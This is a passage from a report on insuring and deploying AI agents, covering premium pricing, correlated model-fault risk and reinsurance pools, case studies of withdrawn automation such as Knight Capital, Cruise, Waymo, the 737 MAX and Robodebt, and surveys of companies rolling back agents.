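As in the researchers' test of targeted review, the results partly follow from the setup, because the new premiums use the same information as the rules that assigned the losses. The portfolio is therefore better evidence of how badly a flat premium fits mixed customers than of how accurate real premiums would be. A harder test used 1,000 real records of coding agents and priced each type of customer with a method calibrated on the other types. For financial customers, the average error fell from $6,080 to $1,890, but there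 were only 41 of them, and the losses were still estimates.

In the same experiments, more accurate premiums left CVaR unchanged, and only intervening before risky actions reduced it. Accurate premiums alone also rarely covered the insurer's claims and administration. Including the CVaR charge with $\lambda$ set to 1 raised the share of simulations in which premiums covered both from 4.5 to 79.8 per cent, but fewer customers bought cover at that price.

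Xu and colleagues also prove that the amount of past data needed to price an agent grows in proportion to the number of features that describe its behaviour. For an agent with a defined role, this number is at most the number of features per step times the maximum number of steps. With ten features and 20 steps, the maximum is 200. Doubling both raises it to 800, which requires about four times as much data. An unrestricted general-purpose agent has no such maximum because it can use any tool for any purpose, so no amount of past data is certain to be enough.

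An insurer could group the agent's behaviour into a few categories, but a claims adjuster then couldn't explain why a task fell into one price band rather than another, and the customer wouldn't know which activities the premium covered. Xu and colleagues don't claim that predicting a general agent's losses is impossible. Insurers already cover professionals who do varied work, without a record of every step, by basing prices on broad facts about the firm and capping payouts. They could cover a general agent the same way, with a less precise price and a low limit on payouts.

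### When one fault reaches every customer

An insurer can't average out a shared model fault by adding customers, just as a deployer can't by handling more tickets. Let $q$ be the chance of such a fault in a year, $N$ the number of customers, $\mu$ the average loss per customer and $\sigma^2$ its variance, in years with and without the shock. The variance of the average loss is

$$\frac{(1-q)\,\sigma^2_{\text{normal}} + q\,\sigma^2_{\text{shock}}}{N} + q(1-q)\,(\mu_{\text{shock}} - \mu_{\text{normal}})^2$$

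The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, which leaves only the second, the limit from Xu and colleagues' model of a common shock.

Suppose each customer has a 2 per cent chance of a 100,000-dollar loss in a normal year, and a 50 per cent chance in a year when the shared model has a serious fault. The table gives the standard deviation of the average loss, in dollars per customer.

| Customers | No shared fault possible | 1 per cent yearly chance of a shared fault |
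|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,000 | 15,550 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 140 | 4,780 |

With 10,000 customers, a normal year costs the insurer about 20 million dollars and a year with the fault costs 500 million. Premiums that matched the average loss would bring in 24.8 million a year, so the insurer would need 20 years of premiums to pay for one bad year. Doubling the number of customers would double the cost of a bad year.

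If the models' faults were independent, spreading customers over four developers' models would reduce the loss from one fault from 500 million dollars to 140 million, though a fault in at least one model would be nearly four times as likely. But most deployers get their models from only a few developers, which is why *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026) describes the risk as both unmodelled and concentrated.

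Insurers pass some of their risk to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. A reinsurer can absorb a larger loss than a small specialist insurer can because it covers unrelated risks, such as AI agents in America and earthquakes in Japan. Covering agents in both countries doesn't spread the risk in the same way if they run the same model, because they could fail together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* includes a scenario in which a severe AI event causes about 100 billion dollars in direct losses, though Rosanes stresses that this is not a forecast.

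Governments have stepped in when private insurers refused risks of this kind. Britain set up Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombings led reinsurers to stop covering terrorism, and the United States created a similar program after September 11. For nuclear power, the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 led to a layered system in which each operator buys private cover, the whole industry contributes if one accident exceeds that cover, and the government acts as a backstop to both.

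The AIUC report sketches an AI version with about 500 million dollars of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. CSIS favours preparing something similar, but only once better incident data exists. The report's sponsor, Fathom, promotes independent AI auditors, which CSIS also recommends. The layered design has an advantage over a plain government guarantee because the companies that cause a loss pay first. Requiring developers to contribute to the pool would also give them a reason to prevent shared faults, which deployers can't fix.

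CSIS admits that the nuclear comparison has limits. Regulators know where every reactor is, whereas companies have built models into millions of business processes. A law would have to define which losses come from one fault, and poor wording can delay a claim for years. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether a $1.4 billion loss resulted from an act of war until they settled in 2024.

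### Can insurers enforce reliability?

Insurers have a direct interest in preventing losses and have sometimes acted on it. US fire insurers founded the association that still drafts model fire codes, and car insurers paid for the crash tests that have shaped vehicle design. Insurers could also encourage safeguards for agents. Review cuts the refund agent's expected loss from 10 dollars to 1 dollar a ticket and costs 1.50 dollars, so an insurer could lower the premium by up to 9 dollars a ticket for a deployer that uses it. A deployer that pays only a tenth of the cost of its failures would save just 90 cents a ticket through review, so it wouldn't buy it on its own. It might if a large customer or a law required it to hold insurance for the full loss.

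The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers' power to act as regulators is more limited than its supporters suppose. Competition is one reason. If an insurer spends 10,000 dollars to audit a deployer and improve its backups, a rival that didn't pay for the audit can offer the safer deployer a lower premium. The first insurer loses the customer and may not pay for such work again.

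The history of cyber insurance supports the sceptics. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover instead of on security, and had enforced their requirements inconsistently. The insurers also reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped to finance more attacks. CSIS notes that the market took about 20 years to mature commercially and never developed good ways to check what customers were doing.

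Agents could be easier to supervise than office networks, because they can log every action and an insurer can plant errors to test a reviewer. But insurers mostly lack that access now. The 144 Lloyd's market participants in a 2025 survey relied more on opinion than on data, because insurers often don't know whether a customer uses AI at all. Insurers' existing checklists may not help much either. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports a claim by Erin Kenneally, whose company sells underwriting evidence, that standard cyber controls made no difference in 92 per cent of AI incidents.

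Insurers seem most likely to improve reliability where an agent has a narrow job and fails often enough to affect next year's premium. An underwriter gets little feedback on a disaster expected once in 30 years, and an insurer that drops its audits will look more profitable than its rivals for most of that time.

CSIS argues that insurers' AI exclusions will slow the use of AI, because for many businesses an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. But exclusions can only deter deployers who notice them. Kenneally thinks many companies have lost AI cover without knowing it, and *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) warns insurance brokers that most of their clients haven't checked whether they are covered. A large company that does notice will bear its own losses, so it has good reason to pay for review. A small one may run the agent uninsured and go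 bankrupt after a serious failure, leaving its customers to bear the remaining losses.

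## Earlier automation withdrawn after rare failures

Companies have not used AI agents for long enough to show how most of the expensive failures end. Failures of older automation are better documented, because investigators have had years to establish what went wrong and who paid. Five such cases come from share trading, driverless cars, airliners and welfare payments. None involved an agent built on a language model, but in each a company or government let software act with little or no checking, and someone eventually had to stop it.

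### Knight Capital

Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router, the software that splits customers' orders and sends them to exchanges, began trading shares that nobody had ordered. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US markets regulator, explains how this happened.

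The router still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the function that signalled to this code when an order was complete, and did not retest the code afterwards. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the old code's flag to activate it. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. When trading opened, the flag activated the old code on the eighth server, which kept sending orders because the old code no longer received the signal that they had been filled.

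The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than 460 million dollars, or about 10 million a minute. (Srivastava and Sah's figure of 440 million was Knight's first estimate.)

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the faulty code, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Knight had also had a warning ten months earlier, when a trading desk left test data in a live system and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether others could also send bad orders. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, which the router would have reached in about a second at that morning's average pace, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the router.

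Knight had also installed the new code in stages, starting on 27 July. But the exchange's programme didn't begin until 1 August, so no stage exposed the code to the orders that set off the fault.

The first attempt to withdraw the software made things worse. Engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the old code then started up on those servers too. Going back to an earlier version is safe only if that version still works. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect the router instead.

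Knight and its shareholders bore nearly all of the loss, although some other traders got worse prices that morning and some got better ones. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Within days, investors rescued it with $400 million in return for most of the company, and it merged with a rival the following July. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, its first penalty under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

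Knight bore almost all of the losses from its failure, so the case doesn't fit the theory that firms neglect reliability because others bear the losses. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster, and a second technician's time would have cost almost nothing. Knight's reviews never covered the possibility that the router might malfunction, so probably nobody had thought of this failure, and making a firm pay for its failures does little to prevent those it hasn't imagined.

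### Uber and Cruise

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from roughly 370 feet away, but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

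Uber had designed the system to rely on the operator, rather than brake hard, once a crash was imminent. It had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. The operator was looking at her phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, a risk that Uber hadn't adequately recognised or controlled. Uber depended on a human operator because it knew its software was unfinished, but it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

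Uber suspended its road tests almost at once, and Arizona's governor barred it from testing there eight days later. By May it had permanently closed its Arizona programme, according to METRO Magazine's *NTSB releases preliminary report on fatal Uber self-driving car crash* (2018). Uber resumed testing on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December and sold its self-driving unit two years later. It settled with the victim's family for an undisclosed sum. Prosecutors charged the operator, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but decided not to charge the company.

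Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, was already carrying passengers in driverless cars when it had its worst crash. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car's sensors didn't detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees summarised the crash in a video call with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but a technical fault kept the part with the dragging from playing. Cruise sent NHTSA the video later that day, but left the dragging out of its written report and out of a further report ten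 days after the crash.

In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet. On 24 October, after the 2 October crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, saying that its cars were unsafe and that it had misrepresented safety information. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost both its permit to carry the public and its permit to test without a driver. Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, reports that Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 cars.

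Cruise paid 500,000 dollars to settle the criminal charge and 1.5 million to NHTSA. These penalties were small compared with the more than 10 billion dollars General Motors had put into the business by December 2024, when it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. Cruise had resumed supervised test drives by then, but it never resumed driverless rides. General Motors blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the crash was probably only one cause of the exit. Even so, losing its permit hurt Cruise far more than the fines did, which suggests that the power to stop an operator can be a much stronger incentive than fines.

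### Waymo's record and its recalls

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, expanded more slowly than Cruise. It began as a Google project in 2009, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Cruise started charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 and was operating in several other cities by the time of its crash.

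There are three sets of figures comparing Waymo with human drivers. Waymo (2024) published a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that counted liability claims, which mostly leave out crashes that were someone else's fault. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a US research institute funded by car insurers, counted crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. Waymo also publishes its own crash data, and the latest release covers crashes up to June 2026.

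| Source | Driverless miles | Measure | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo and Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Property damage claims | 88% fewer |
| Waymo and Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Injury claims | 92% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Crashes a person would report | 68% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Crashes with injuries | 81% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with injuries | 82% fewer |
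| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer |

In the claims study, Waymo had only two injury claims, both still open, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. With so few claims, the true reduction could be between roughly 72 and 99 per cent. The reduction was similar, at 90 per cent, when Waymo was compared with human drivers of recent models.

IIHS is more independent, and its figure for injury crashes is close to Waymo's own. Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent below it in San Francisco, and 4 per cent above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the streets where they drive. Waymo's total distance is close to the 275 million miles without a death in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but its headline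 figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show whether its death rate is lower.

The human benchmarks in Waymo's data exclude freeways, where its cars have had their most persistent trouble. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. It had paused freeway rides in May, and resumed them later in the year. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, with no injuries or collisions.

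On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". In one incident, three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame; in another, a car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, though the DMV had no authority there. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the restriction. Later in November, Waymo recalled its fleet of 4,488 cars twice on the same day, once because cars entered closed lanes and once because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. One of the two problems still had no fix at the end of the month.

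Waymo's freeway withdrawal is unusual because it came before anyone was injured and covered only part of the service. Waymo still drives on ordinary streets in 15 metropolitan areas, and tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. In September it completed a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, although its cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger (Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Cutting back to the tasks a system does well costs a deployer much less than losing the whole business, as Cruise did.

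Waymo has expanded slowly, but it may be about to speed up. DiMauro (2026) reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that the company plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 and has raised $5 billion in debt. Stumpf reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that it also wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean adding about 3,500 in December. If 4,488 cars had eleven closed-lane incidents in 40 days, 20,000 cars would have about 49 in the same time, assuming they used freeways as much and the software didn't improve. The risk per mile would be the same, but there would be more than four times as many incidents that could kill a construction worker.

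### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automated flight control called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it was pointing too high. The aircraft carried two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia while the pilots struggled to pull it up. All 189 people on board died. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

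Aviation's rule against catastrophic single failures didn't prevent this, because Boeing had classed an MCAS malfunction as less than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. A US congressional committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Most airline pilots couldn't prepare for a malfunction, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. As in Uber's car, a person was expected to catch the software's mistake and had very little time to do so.

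After the first crash, the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway nose-down movement and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The congressional committee found that an FAA analysis in December 2018 had estimated about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. That averages one every three years over a life of about 45 years, and the implied risk was even lower at first because the estimate assumed a far larger future fleet. A few more months of flying may therefore have looked like a modest risk. The next crash came about three months after the analysis, so the estimate was probably too low.

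China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and other countries followed. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, three days after the second crash and 135 days after the first. The US grounding lasted 20 months, until November 2020. When the aircraft returned to service, MCAS compared readings from both sensors, switched itself off if they disagreed, and could push the nose down only once for each event. The FAA also required new training for pilots.

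Boeing put its direct costs at about 20 billion dollars, much of it compensation to airlines for aircraft they couldn't fly. In 2021, it agreed to pay another 2.5 billion, including 500 million for victims' families, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. A company can therefore pay heavily for a failure even when the worst harm falls on others. But most of the cost came from the grounding, so Boeing would have paid far less if regulators had kept treating the first crash as a pilot training problem.

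### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments from people on benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the scheme took annual income from tax records and, where it had no better information, spread it evenly over the year.

Suppose someone earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while on benefits. The year's income of 26,000 dollars averages 1,000 a fortnight. The software would count 1,000 dollars of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned, it would calculate a debt of 6,500 dollars that the person didn't owe.

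Government staff had previously checked discrepancies like this by hand. Under the automated scheme, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The errors weren't rare, because averaging gave wrong results for almost anyone whose income had varied. Robodebt belongs with the other cases because each error was small and affected a different person, while the government bore none of the loss at first.

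In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way would not be lawful without new legislation, according to the 2023 report of Australia's Royal Commission into the scheme. The government went ahead without new legislation. News outlets reported many complaints in early 2017, and members of the tribunal that reviews benefit decisions began ruling against averaged debts that year. The government kept sending notices and didn't appeal against the rulings; an appeal would have produced a public judgment. It stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

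By then, the government had claimed about 1.7 billion Australian dollars from more than 400,000 people and collected roughly 750 million of it. The Royal Commission heard evidence linking the scheme to suicides. In 2020, the government agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay 112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another 475 million. It never resumed the averaging, though it still uses income data to look for overpayments.

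The government gained money whenever someone paid a wrong debt notice, so its liability share was below zero until the courts became involved. This is a stronger version of the refund agent case, in which the deployer has little reason to look for underpayments. When mistakes bring in money, a system can also look more successful as it makes more of them.

### Why some withdrawals took minutes and others years

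The table measures the time from the first serious harm until the automation stopped. For Robodebt, it counts from 2015, when the scheme began.

| Case | Time to withdrawal | Who bore most of the harm | Who forced it | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 45 minutes | Knight's shareholders | Knight | Trading, under new investors |
| Uber | About a day | The pedestrian | Uber, then Arizona | Limited tests nine months later |
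| Cruise | About three weeks | The pedestrian | California's DMV | Supervised tests only |
| 737 MAX | 135 days | Passengers and crew | National regulators | The aircraft, with new software, after 20 months |
| Robodebt | About four years | Benefit recipients | Recipients' legal challenges | No debts based on averaging alone |

Knight and Robodebt fit the prediction that deployers act faster when they bear the loss themselves, but the harm was also easier to see at Knight. Its staff could watch its position grow on a screen, whereas each Robodebt recipient saw a single letter and often couldn't tell whether it was wrong. These two cases alone aren't enough to separate the effect of who paid from the effect of how visible the harm was.

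In the car and 737 MAX cases, outsiders bore the worst of the harm, and the harm was visible. All three withdrawals came within months, which is some evidence that visible harm can lead to withdrawal even when the company bears a small share of the liability, provided a regulator has the power to stop the system. It also seems to matter how clearly the harm can be attributed to the system. The harm from the Lion Air crash was visible, but the airline's maintenance and the pilots' response were also possible explanations. A second crash with the same pattern made those explanations much less convincing, and regulators grounded the plane within days. Cruise's incomplete report similarly delayed attribution, on a smaller scale, because regulators took longer to understand what the car had done.

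The cost of stopping could also explain some of the differences. Uber's test cars earned no fares, so parking them cost the company little, while grounding nearly 400 aircraft disrupted airlines worldwide. Stopping Robodebt meant giving up savings the government had already budgeted for. The Australian government ran the scheme itself and was also the authority best placed to halt it, while the ombudsman who investigated it in 2017 could only make recommendations.

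Fast withdrawal also helps less when the damage happens quickly. Knight stopped its router sooner than anyone else in the table stopped a system, and still nearly went bankrupt. An automatic limit would have helped it far more than a faster decision by its staff.

### What these cases can't prove

Five cases are far too few to measure how much visibility or liability affects the speed of withdrawal, especially since they differ in so many other ways. They are also a biased sample, because each became famous for a failure large enough to prompt an official investigation. They therefore can't show how often automation fails, or how often companies fix a fault before outsiders notice.

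Investigations make warnings look more useful than they were at the time. Suppose 1,000 firms ignore automated emails much like Knight's, and one of them has a disaster. Investigators who studied only such disasters might find an ignored warning every time, even though the other 999 firms ignored theirs without a disaster. To learn whether reading the emails is worth the staff's time, they would also have to count the warnings at those firms.

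Successful automation is less well documented because nobody has to explain it. Waymo is an exception partly because it chooses to publish its driverless mileage. IIHS found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles between 2021 and 2024 but couldn't calculate a crash rate because Cruise hadn't published how far its cars drove. Cruise's cars may therefore have been safer than human drivers on average, though California could still have been right to remove them given the false report. They may also have been much worse than Waymo's, in which case the DMV acted late.

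Quiet failures are also missing, because nobody connected the harm they caused to the software. Robodebt could easily have remained one of them. The early tribunal rulings against it were unpublished, most people who received a notice had no lawyer, and many paid. A fairer comparison would choose automated systems before anyone knew how they turned out, then record every warning and failure and how long each took to fix. Regulators could require these records for new systems, but nobody can reconstruct them for most old ones.

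## How companies have deployed, restricted and withdrawn agents

Surveys include companies whose agents have never made the news, so they can partly correct for the bias towards famous failures. In 2026, estimates of how many companies used agents ranged widely, mostly because the respondents and questions differed between surveys.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 per cent of American businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. This covers AI of any kind, so the share using agents must have been lower. Most businesses are small, however, and the firms using AI employ about 32 per cent of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which draws on the same survey. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that 18 per cent of firms had adopted AI at the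 end of 2025, while 41 per cent of individuals said they used generative AI for work.

Consultancies, which tend to survey senior people at larger companies, report much wider use of agents. In KPMG's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026), 32 per cent of companies were deploying and scaling agents and a further 27 per cent were coordinating several. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) put deployment in the US above 50 per cent in June.

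McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) gives much lower figures than KPMG's survey because it covers each business function separately. Only 12 per cent of respondents were scaling agents in IT, the leading function, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. KPMG counts a company with one agent in active use as a deployer, though the company may be scaling none in most of its departments.

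The highest deployment figure for a single use comes from Sinch, a Swedish company that sells businesses messaging and calling infrastructure. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) found that 62 per cent of the companies surveyed had an agent dealing with customers, and 88 per cent expected to have one by the end of 2026. The survey excluded companies with no plans to use AI to deal with customers.

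| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | US businesses of all sizes | Any use of AI | 17–20% |
| McKinsey | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Scaling agents in IT | 12% |
| KPMG, US | Business leaders | Deploying agents | Over 50% |
| KPMG, global | Business leaders in 20 countries | Scaling or coordinating agents | 59% |
| Sinch | 2,527 managers at firms with at least 1,000 staff | A live agent for customer communications | 62% |

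More than half of large companies therefore probably had at least one agent in production by late 2026, but few used them widely in any one part of the business.

Companies also seem to have tightened human review as their agents went live. KPMG (2026) found that 63 per cent of US organisations required a person to validate agents' outputs in the first quarter of 2026, up from 22 per cent a year earlier. Some of the rise may come from companies that had no agents to validate in early 2025. In KPMG's survey for the last quarter of 2025, 60 per cent of the 130 respondents didn't let agents reach sensitive data without human oversight. With a sample that small, the true share could be from about 52 to 68 per cent. Requiring someone to look at the output also doesn't guarantee a useful review, as Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands showed.

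### How many companies have withdrawn an agent

Sinch's best-known finding is that 74 per cent of companies with agents in production had rolled one back or shut one down. If that applies only to the 62 per cent with live agents, it is about 46 per cent of the companies surveyed. The press release from Sinch (2026) gives the figure as 74 per cent of enterprises, without limiting it to those with agents in production.

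The broad wording of the survey question also makes the result sound more dramatic than it is. Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) counts any company that had ever rolled back or shut down a deployed agent because of a governance failure, whether it switched off one chatbot for an afternoon or gave up on agents altogether. The most common reason was exposure of customers' personal data, at 31 per cent, followed by invented answers or risk to the brand, at 22 per cent. Another 16 per cent mainly blamed a lack of records showing what the agent had done.

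Companies with several agents have more chances to answer yes. Suppose a company eventually withdraws 29 per cent of the agents it deploys, each independently of the others. With four agents, the probability that it has withdrawn at least one is

$$1 - 0.71^4 \approx 0.75$$

So the result could be near 74 per cent even if most agents stayed in service. Sinch didn't publish the number of agents per company, but the average company used AI in 3.3 channels, such as email and web chat.

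Among companies that described their guardrails as fully mature, 81 per cent had withdrawn an agent. Sinch's preferred explanation is better detection. Its product chief, Daniel Morris, told the trade press that the most advanced organisations "aren't failing less; they're seeing failures sooner", as quoted in University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*. The survey offers some support for this, as 77 per cent of technical leaders reported withdrawals, against 69 per cent of business leaders. Evidently some managers don't hear about every withdrawal, and they may hear even less about failures that never led to one.

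It is also possible that the agents at these companies really are worse, or at least do riskier work. For example, a company that trusts its guardrails may give its agents access to more customer data. Morris himself has argued elsewhere that if governance were the solution, the most mature teams would withdraw fewer agents.

Companies with more agents are more likely to have withdrawn one, which could explain the seven-point gap without better monitoring or worse agents. In the example above, a company with five agents would have an 82 per cent chance of having withdrawn one. Sinch found that in financial services, the companies with the most mature guardrails were also the furthest along in deployment, so they may have had more agents to withdraw. Some companies may also have built their guardrails after an embarrassing failure. The survey didn't collect the number of failures per million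 conversations or the date of each failure, which would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

Sinch sells communications infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that the trouble lies there. It says that satisfaction with infrastructure predicts success better than anything else it measured. Its evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction with infrastructure and confidence in deployment, the highest of 4,656 pairs of variables. But confidence is different from success, and in Sinch's own figures 75 per cent of confident companies had withdrawn an agent, about the same as everyone else. According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), an independent panel supplied the respondents in January 2026, so there is less reason to doubt the answers than the interpretation.

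The research firm Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40 per cent of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. Articles about failed agents often cite this forecast, but nobody can check it for another year. Sinch's survey doesn't confirm it, because a company that withdraws an agent can fix it and put it back. Gartner's analyst described most of the projects as early experiments, many of which would never have reached customers. Some of the projects didn't involve real agents, since Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents had a genuine one (Cyprus Mail, 2025).

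### What Ford, Klarna and Commonwealth Bank reversed

Three companies are regularly cited as having replaced people with AI and later reversed the decision, but none of them withdrew an autonomous agent after a rare but serious failure.

Ford provides the closest example on cost. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that recalls were costing the company 4.8 billion dollars a year by mid-2024. Over three years, Ford hired about 350 veteran engineers, some of them former employees, to look for design faults, train younger staff and reprogram its AI tools. Its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, said Ford had relied "more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. In TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, another executive, Charles Poon, admits that Ford mistakenly thought feeding its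 design requirements to AI would be enough to produce good products.

These were quality and design tools, and nothing in Ford's statements suggests that they acted on their own. Ford also kept its AI, and it uses cameras and image-recognition software to check parts in 33 plants, where an operator makes any corrections.

A design fault can still do as much damage as a rare, very costly failure, because the factory repeats it in every car. Ford expected one recall of nearly 700,000 vehicles to cost 570 million dollars, or a little over 800 dollars a vehicle. If each of the 350 veteran engineers cost 250,000 dollars a year, together they would cost less than 2 per cent of the 4.8 billion, so preventing 2 per cent of those recall costs would cover the expense. However, no executive has linked a particular recall to an AI tool.

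Ford has since risen to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new cars, though the survey covers only the first three months of ownership and Ford remains the most recalled carmaker in America. The engineers, who number roughly 300 by Ford's count, don't account for all of the improvement. The company also replaced about two thirds of the senior leaders in its industrial operations, involved suppliers earlier and overhauled its software testing (Ford, 2026).

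Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had an ordinary quality problem. In 2024, it said its customer-service chatbot was doing the work of 700 people. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and that "what you end up having is lower quality" (The Star, *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, 2025). He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

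Klarna's reversal was much smaller than the headlines implied. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the new freelance service then had two workers, and that Klarna still called itself "AI-first" and wasn't replacing most staff who left. The chatbot also had limited freedom. An engineer who tested it found that it recited company documents and quickly passed him to a person, though he praised it for not inventing answers. Siemiatkowski said that by the third quarter of 2025 the chatbot was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million (CX Dive, 2025).

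The dispute at Commonwealth Bank of Australia was mainly about jobs. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* says the bank introduced a voice bot in June 2025 to screen incoming calls and pass customers to the right specialist. MPA's *Brokers raise AI concerns as Commonwealth Bank wields the axe* adds that the bot also checked identities and balances, and had reportedly cut calls by 2,000 a week. In July the bank announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs.

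By contrast, the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* reports that call volumes were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the cuts. It told Information Age that it hadn't considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs weren't redundant. The bank didn't say the bot had failed, and didn't withdraw it. Both sides could be right about the calls, since the bot could have taken 2,000 a week while total demand grew by more.

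| Company | System | What went wrong | What stayed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Automated quality and design tools | Costly defects | Reprogrammed tools and AI cameras |
| Klarna | Customer-service chatbot | Lower quality of service | The chatbot, with a larger workload |
| Commonwealth Bank | Voice bot that screened calls | The bank misjudged how many staff it needed | The bot |

All three companies had overestimated how much human work the software could replace, a mistake that may be common. In McKinsey's survey, the share of respondents who said AI had reduced their workforce was about half the share who had expected this a year earlier.

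### Deployers that gave agents more work

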